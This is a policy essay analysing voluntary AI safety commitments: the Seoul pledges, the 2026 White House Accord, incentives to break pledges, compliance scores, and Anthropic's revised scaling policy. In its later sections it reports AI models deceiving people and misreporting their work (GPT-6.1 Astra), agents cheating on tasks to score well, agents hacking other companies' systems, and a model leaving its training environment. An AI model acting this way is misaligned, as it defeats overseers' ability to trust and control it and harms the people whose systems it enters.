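At Seoul, sixteen companies went further and said when they would stop developing or deploying a model. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

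That is a real if-then commitment, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, once to qualify the duty to assess risks before and during training. A company can keep information from the public if it judges that publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. It must explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that none do. Its approach "may evolve", so it could loosen a threshold that its newest model was about to cross, provided it published its reasons.

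Three of the best-known frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the summit. Their structure is similar. The developer picks a few dangers, usually including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes the level of capability at which each becomes serious. It tests its models for signs that they are approaching that level. If a model reaches it, the developer commits to securing the model against theft and limiting its use to prevent misuse by customers. The framework also names the people who make the decision.

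The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat, and OpenAI promised to have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level would also need safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

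Such a framework is far more informative than a promise to be responsible, because experts can argue about whether the level is set correctly. It still leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. The company decides what counts as "meaningful" help, designs or commissions the tests, and interprets the results. It also loses money if those results delay a product.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

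On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

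The Accord has four layers of control, and its language is more managerial than that of the 2023 commitments. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will "implement robust internal controls" to monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems, and "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work. It will also work with an independent external auditor and "designate an independent committee of the board" to receive all the reports.

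This settles who is supposed to check, which the 2023 commitments did not. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a weak control that worked as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. None of the four layers includes a capability threshold or a promise to hold back a model, so on the central issue of when to stop, the companies promised less than they had at Seoul.

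The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some in December, according to the Reuters report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January. Because of that wording, a company could miss the review deadline and still claim to have kept its word, which it plainly could not do if it failed to hire an auditor on time.

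| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signers | 7 American companies | 16 companies from several countries | 6 American companies |
| Most demanding promise | Outside experts attack major new models | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold | An external auditor and a board committee |
| Who checks | Nobody named | The company, with outsiders "if at all" | An auditor the company hires |
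| Main way out | Narrow scope; "work toward" | The company sets and can change the thresholds | The company decides what its controls should do |

### Why a company would promise anything

Some executives probably do worry about extreme AI risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may seem, because companies list even unlikely risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. But even executives who don't worry about extinction have a problem if their company's AI agents break into someone else's computers.

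Companies freely admit that reputation is a motive. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the basic idea of the Accord was to give Americans and "our customers confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the same meeting that safety "is how trust is earned". A company can sometimes earn that trust just by appearing careful, at least until something goes wrong.

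Companies also gain from common standards. If they all test for the same dangers in similar ways, a customer or a government can compare the results, and no company has to invent its own methods. The signers of the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set such standards. Setting them together carries a legal risk, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A shared test for hacking ability is easier to defend in court than a shared decision to release models more slowly, although slower releases might do more for safety.

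One reason companies make voluntary commitments is to avoid a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out a theory of this for pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). People harmed by a factory can press for regulation, but organising takes time and money. If the firm reduces its pollution somewhat beforehand, they may decide that regulation is no longer worth the effort.

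Suppose a law would cost a company 10 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected cost is 5. If a pledge that costs 2 cuts that chance to 20%, the expected cost falls to 4: 2 for the pledge and 2 for the law. The company should therefore make the pledge, and it would pay up to 3 for it, since that is how much the pledge reduces the expected cost of the law. But if the law had only a 10% chance of passing to begin with, even a pledge that removed the threat entirely would save just 1, so the company should not spend 2 on it.

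The theory therefore predicts that firms will restrain themselves more where regulation is a greater threat. In American data on toxic chemicals, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that releases fell more in states where conservation groups had more members, their rough measure of the threat. They also showed that, under some conditions, this restraint can benefit both the public and the firms, since neither has to pay for a political fight. However, federal law required the factories to report their releases, so the public could see whether they had cleaned up. AI companies report mostly on themselves, and a pledge can reduce the pressure on legislators to act long before anyone knows whether the company has kept it.

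The theory fits the 2023 commitments quite well, because the Biden administration was openly seeking legislation. It fits the Accord less well. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump already opposed a federal law and that Congress was at an impasse. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance described the administration as preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. With so little chance of a federal law under Trump, the companies had little need for a pledge to prevent one. They may have been thinking of laws from the states, which had already passed many on AI, or of laws under the next president. They may also simply have wanted to stay on good terms with Trump.

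Whatever their reasons for pledging, all the companies benefit if the pledges prevent a law. In the example, a company that leaves the pledge to its rivals faces the same 20% chance of a law but pays nothing for the pledge, so its expected cost is 2 instead of 4. Every company therefore has a reason to want the others to promise, which helps explain why companies tend to make pledges as a group at a public ceremony. Everyone signs at the ceremony, but each company still decides in private how much to spend on keeping its promise.

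### A game with two companies

Competition makes that decision harder. Suppose two developers have both promised two months of safety tests before each release. A company that skips the tests reaches customers first. In the table, higher numbers are better for the company, and company A's result is listed first.

| | B keeps the pledge | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pledge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
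| A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B keeps the pledge, company A gets a payoff of 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 2 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore gains 1 by breaking the pledge whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both break it and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each they would have had by keeping it. This is the prisoner's dilemma, game theory's standard example of two sensible decisions producing a result neither side wants. Both executives could care about safety and still end up there if each cares more about staying in business.

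A penalty larger than 1 for breaking the pledge makes keeping it the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a company whose rival keeps the pledge gets 2.5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival breaks the pledge, the company gets 0.5 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. But the company will discount a penalty that it may escape. If outsiders notice only one broken pledge in four, the penalty has to be larger than 4 to have the same effect.

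The numbers in the table measure only what happens to the companies. They would be the same even if skipping the tests also exposed millions of people outside the companies to a small chance of disaster, which is the best argument for having someone other than the companies set the penalty.

### What a broken promise costs

Several groups can impose a penalty, but they notice different kinds of breach and care about different kinds of harm.

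Bad publicity is the quickest penalty for breaking a commitment, and its size depends on how clear the promise was. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Governments that want to announce new promises have a reason not to dwell on old ones. When the magazine asked the British government a month later whether voluntary commitments were enough, it described the Seoul commitments as "a historic first".

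Employees can see breaches that outsiders can't, and companies don't want to lose skilled researchers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. A departure like that hurts the company twice, because it loses a researcher and its rival gains one. Employees can also talk to journalists. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed security warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. The threat of departures and leaks is weaker if the worried employees leave early, since those who remain may be less concerned about breaches.

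Customers can take their business elsewhere or make a safety promise enforceable by writing it into a contract, but they do most to enforce the promises that protect them. A bank has good reason to insist that an AI agent stay out of systems it has no permission to enter. It has much less reason to pay extra for protection against engineered viruses, because a pandemic would hurt the bank no more than anyone else.

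Investors could impose large penalties, but many of them bought shares because they expected fast growth. The prospectus that warned of existential risk also described a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks what investors want can conflict with safety.

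American law on deceptive business claims comes closest to making a voluntary commitment enforceable. Even without an AI law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In 2011, for example, it charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and accepted an order on its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception and has to wait for it to break an order.

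Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Accord, warns signers that private parties as well as regulators could bring such cases. It adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act against a publicly traded company if departing from its commitment amounted to a material misrepresentation to investors. The Accord could also affect companies that didn't sign it, because a court or an insurer might come to expect its four layers of any reasonably careful developer.

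It is unclear how willing officials are to bring such a case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misused models, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. But he put the FTC's chairman among the leaders of his new Super Intelligence Force, and Crowell & Moring report that the FTC and state attorneys general are investigating AI companies more aggressively.

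Deception law also perversely encourages companies to promise less, or to word their promises more vaguely. It can punish a company that falsely says it has hired an auditor, but it can do little about one that promised to "work toward" something, and nothing about one that made no promise. It also doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing a commitment.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can make its own promise conditional on its rivals' behavior instead of waiting for someone to punish them. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

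In the game, a conditional promise protects the careful company from being stuck with 1 while its rival gets 4. It also gives the rival a reason to keep its own pledge, provided the two companies meet again and can see what the other has done. Suppose the game repeats with each new model, and each company keeps the pledge until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. A company that breaks the pledge gets 4 instead of 3 this time, and 2 instead of 3 every time after that. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, it gains 1 now and loses *d*/(1 − *d*) later. Keeping the pledge is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so a reasonably patient company has reason to keep it even without a regulator.

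But AI companies may not be patient. An executive who believes that the first company to automate AI research will win everything doesn't expect many more rounds of competition. Companies also can't see each other's tests, and one that wrongly suspects a rival of cheating may relax its own safeguards, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. With six or sixteen companies instead of two, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. A promise to be careful only as long as everyone else is careful therefore gives the public the least protection when some companies are careless, which is when the public needs it most.

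### The case for voluntary commitments

There are still good arguments for voluntary commitments, and one is speed. The law firm DWT argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that commitments provide "some measure of accountability" while governments finalise and pass binding rules. The companies made the first White House commitments about four months after GPT-4 came out, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

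Developers also know details that legislators don't. A threshold for dangerous help with biology depends on what models can do, which tests detect it and which safeguards work, and all of these can change within months. If a parliament had written the tests of 2023 into law, developers might still be running them on models for which they were long outdated. A company can update its own framework faster, but it can also weaken the framework, so this argument for voluntary commitments is much stronger when outsiders can see each change and the reasons for it.

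Voluntary commitments can cover companies in several countries at once, which may be their hardest advantage to replace. NCC Group's *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI Development* (2024) notes that the Seoul signers came from the United States, China and the Middle East, among other places. Zhipu.ai is Chinese, G42 is based in Abu Dhabi, and Mistral AI is French. No legislature has authority over all of their research, and a treaty covering them would have taken years to negotiate, if their governments had agreed to one at all. South Korea's science minister similarly said, in Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024), that no country or company could ensure AI safety alone.

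Many people who welcomed the commitments saw them as temporary. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) called the 2023 commitments "a valuable first step" that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio told Tech Monitor (2024) that the Seoul commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Zuckerberg both described the 2026 Accord as a start. The Accord came more than three years after the 2023 commitments, in which five of its six companies had already promised to let outside experts test their models.

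## Whether companies have kept their commitments

No public authority is responsible for judging whether AI companies have kept the commitments they made at the White House and in Seoul. Academics and campaigners assess this instead, relying mostly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough assessment. It covers the fifteen companies that joined the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers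 scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had only about five months to act. Scores were weakest on the security of model weights, where the average is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results section. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which gets no points in the text but full marks in a chart.

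Both figures are low, but a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had acted. The companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. An average of 23% could mean that companies have taken about a quarter of the promised measures and publicised them all, or that they have taken nearly all of them and publicised a quarter. Some secrecy is probably unnecessary, since at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security questions.

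Other scores are too generous. The average score for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, but half the companies made no images or audio, so they could hardly fail. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps towards meeting a commitment even when they also did something that undermined it. They had little choice, because the commitments don't specify how much protection is enough.

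The two groups of companies that signed in 2023 made slightly different commitments. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, while the September commitments covered models more powerful than the company's own best model. The September version could therefore apply to a weak model if the company's earlier models were weaker still.

Even perfect scores would not show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Measuring the commitments' effect would require scoring companies the same way for early 2023, before any had signed.

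### The Seoul deadline

One Seoul promise is much easier to check. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve companies with published frameworks, out of twenty that had signed by then. Two of the twelve, Magic and Nvidia, signed after Seoul. So ten of the original sixteen had published by the summit, if one counts the framework xAI labelled a draft.

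Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute published no framework, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed them as being without one in December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Missing the deadline had no formal consequences for any of them.

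IBM shows why a disclosure score can mislead. On the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies reveal about their main models, IBM scored 95 out of 100 while the average was 40, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). IBM had the highest score in the index but had not published the one document it promised at Seoul. The average had fallen from 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had also added new questions and companies, so some of the fall may not reflect growing secrecy.

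Counting frameworks also doesn't show whether they restrain companies. A company could meet the deadline with a framework that doesn't link dangerous test results to release decisions, so someone has to read the frameworks and judge them.

### Grades from a campaigning organisation

For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst in what the panel called existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of very capable systems. The highest grade in that area was a D+, according to the institute's two-page summary.

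The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral judge of AI companies. It organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Its panel of seven includes Stuart Russell, who signed both the letter and the statement, David Krueger, who proposed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Sneha Revanur, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047. These panellists know the subject well, but a panel of people who opposed regulation might have given higher grades. The institute publishes only average grades, so readers can't tell how much the panellists disagreed.

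The reviewers also graded companies against their own view of good practice, not the companies' commitments, so a company can fail even if it made no commitment or kept a weak one. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, received a D- for its safety framework although it has not published one. The institute attributes the grade largely to Chinese regulation.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework promised at Seoul (METR) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
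|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
| Google | 77% | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | Not published by December 2025 | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published, at first as a draft | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | Not published by December 2025 | F |

The three columns agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they all depend heavily on what companies disclose. Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results from Gray Swan, a start-up that measured how often AI agents cheat to get a good score on a task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, though its co-founder Zico Kolter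 joined OpenAI's board in 2024. No company had promised a particular rate of cheating, so even a high rate would not break a commitment.

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

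### How Anthropic rewrote its pause commitment

Anthropic's revision is the best documented of the four. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpaced its safety procedures. The October 2024 version was firmer, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes it as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

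Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains no such general promise. Anthropic now commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, that term means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018-2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

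| | Version 2 (October 2024) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would hold a model back | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | If the model is highly capable, and Anthropic either has a clear lead or faces only careful competitors |
| If a competitor is careless | A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards | No commitment to delay |
| Security against hackers working for a state | Anthropic's own commitment, for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |

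Neither situation covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would be most tempted to hurry.

Anthropic's old policy was less absolute than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote made all of its commitments conditional in principle. On their reading, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if other companies were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept the safeguards it already had.

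In the new policy, Anthropic gives competition as the reason for the change. It argues that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had done less than it had hoped. The highest level of security might also be impossible for one company, since a RAND report called it "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

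Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the point of the policy. Williams and Freund add that, under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for letting people believe its commitment to pause was binding. They also argue that if competition really is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They disliked the revision at first, but came to prefer an honest retreat to a promise Anthropic would not have kept.

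Anthropic did not technically break the old commitment. It had always said it would revise the policy, it published the new version with its reasons, and it says that no developer had yet had to stop alone while others went ahead. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly when a company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it faced that situation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. The board member may be right that the old rule was too rigid, but it was useful to outsiders because it was rigid.

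In exchange, outsiders get more information. Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and now issues a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. The reports explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, so it could disclose that it considers a model dangerous and still release it. An outside reviewer has to check a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic said in February that none of its models yet required this review.

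By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three more versions, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking it to restore the pause commitment.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also given up revenue for safety, and OpenAI is the clearest recent case. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra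 release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

This decision is hard to attribute to a prior commitment. The levels in OpenAI's framework measure how much harm a model could do, for example by helping with weapons or cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra had already reached Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with restrictions. Its successor failed on honesty and obedience, and in the remarks reported by Rai and Mint, Jain referred to a "bar", not a level in the framework.

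OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. On 20 September, another of its models, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. Another scandal would have done the company serious damage, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and lies about it. A company with no safety framework might also have held the model back.

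The decision may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it first appeared. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), so customers waited only weeks for a newer model. Astra was the company's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters because of the model's risk levels. These steps fit the framework better, since it requires safeguards before the release of a model at that level, although OpenAI still decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient.

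OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up some sales to satisfy the US government, rather than to honour a pledge. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models because of their hacking abilities.

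The best evidence that a commitment changed a company's behaviour comes from the policy that Anthropic later weakened. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It had developed those filters to comply with the policy, and it applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This is Anthropic's own account, but the policy had named the danger and called for these measures before the company took them. Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable. The case suggests that a commitment can get a company to spend money on safety, but not that it could make the company stop while its competitors carried on.

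Someone defending these frameworks could add that OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra because it employed people to look for them, and that companies might employ fewer such people if they had never promised to test their models. That is plausible, though a company that sells AI agents needs to know whether they follow instructions even if it has made no such promise.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

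Chemical companies made similar promises decades earlier, and researchers have had time to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded later that decade by adopting Responsible Care, a programme from Canada. Every member had to promise to follow the programme's codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. Members assessed their own progress, nobody outside the industry had to verify it, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

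Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that federal law required factories to report, covering more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

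Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later reached a similar conclusion about pollution with data up to 2001. But in a companion study, they found that members had about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, because its own customers would have been among the first to suffer from an agent that ignored instructions.

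In the 2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems and to report more of their performance publicly. But the auditors certify how a company manages its risks, not how much it pollutes, and a plant with a well-run system can still have high emissions. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution. The auditors in the White House Accord also check only a company's own controls.

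The comparison with AI fails in several ways, and some of the differences favour AI companies. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, so a careless one could go unnoticed. There are only a few frontier developers, and journalists, competitors and their own employees watch them closely. But the effect of AI commitments is harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same emissions. Nearly all the leading American AI developers have signed voluntary commitments, which leaves hardly any non-signatories for comparison, and there is no unit for extreme AI risk equivalent to tonnes of a toxic chemical.

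Pollution also does its damage slowly enough that researchers can learn from ten years of data and an industry can then tighten its rules. The AI break-ins of 2026 gave developers some early failures to learn from, but a company might keep all its promises about break-ins and still be unprepared for a model that its staff could not shut down.

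## How statements, commitments and laws feed into one another

Employees often know whether an AI company is keeping its commitments long before outside assessors do. Some have publicly warned about their own industry, and in July 2026 more than a thousand signed a letter alongside several of their executives. Companies have made new promises alongside these appeals, and legislators have turned some older promises into law.

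### Warnings from inside the companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Hill reported that six of them withheld their names. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They asked developers to stop forbidding criticism about risk, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to retaliate against people who spoke out.

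The next big letter from insiders, *Pacing the Frontier*, had their employers' support. Published on 28 July 2026, it asks the US government to back international work on tools that could control how fast automated AI research advances. The signers feared that AI systems would soon do so much of this research that capabilities would grow faster than anyone could understand them. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, but did not ask for a pause.

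Over 1,000 AI researchers turned to governments because they thought no company could slow down alone. Each company and country is under pressure to keep going while its rivals do. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The letter doesn't specify the tools. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later suggested that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance.

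In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Fortune reported more than 1,200 the next day, Information Age more than 1,250 by 31 July, and the programmer Simon Willison 1,324 by 2 August. Almost half of the first 1,134 signatories (533) worked at Anthropic, with 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which is surprising because their bosses endorsed the letter.

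The list of signatories includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Sam Altman is not among the executives at the top of the list, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore partly a company text and weaker evidence of employees' independent opinions than *A Right to Warn*.

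OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly endorsed the letter. This required little of them, because the signers were asking the government to act. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that a few days earlier, OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can consistently support both letters, but pacing is harder to enforce when thousands of people can develop a model further on their own computers.

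The Decoder noted that the signers also disagreed with one another. Some worried that a future system for pacing would favour a few large companies. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

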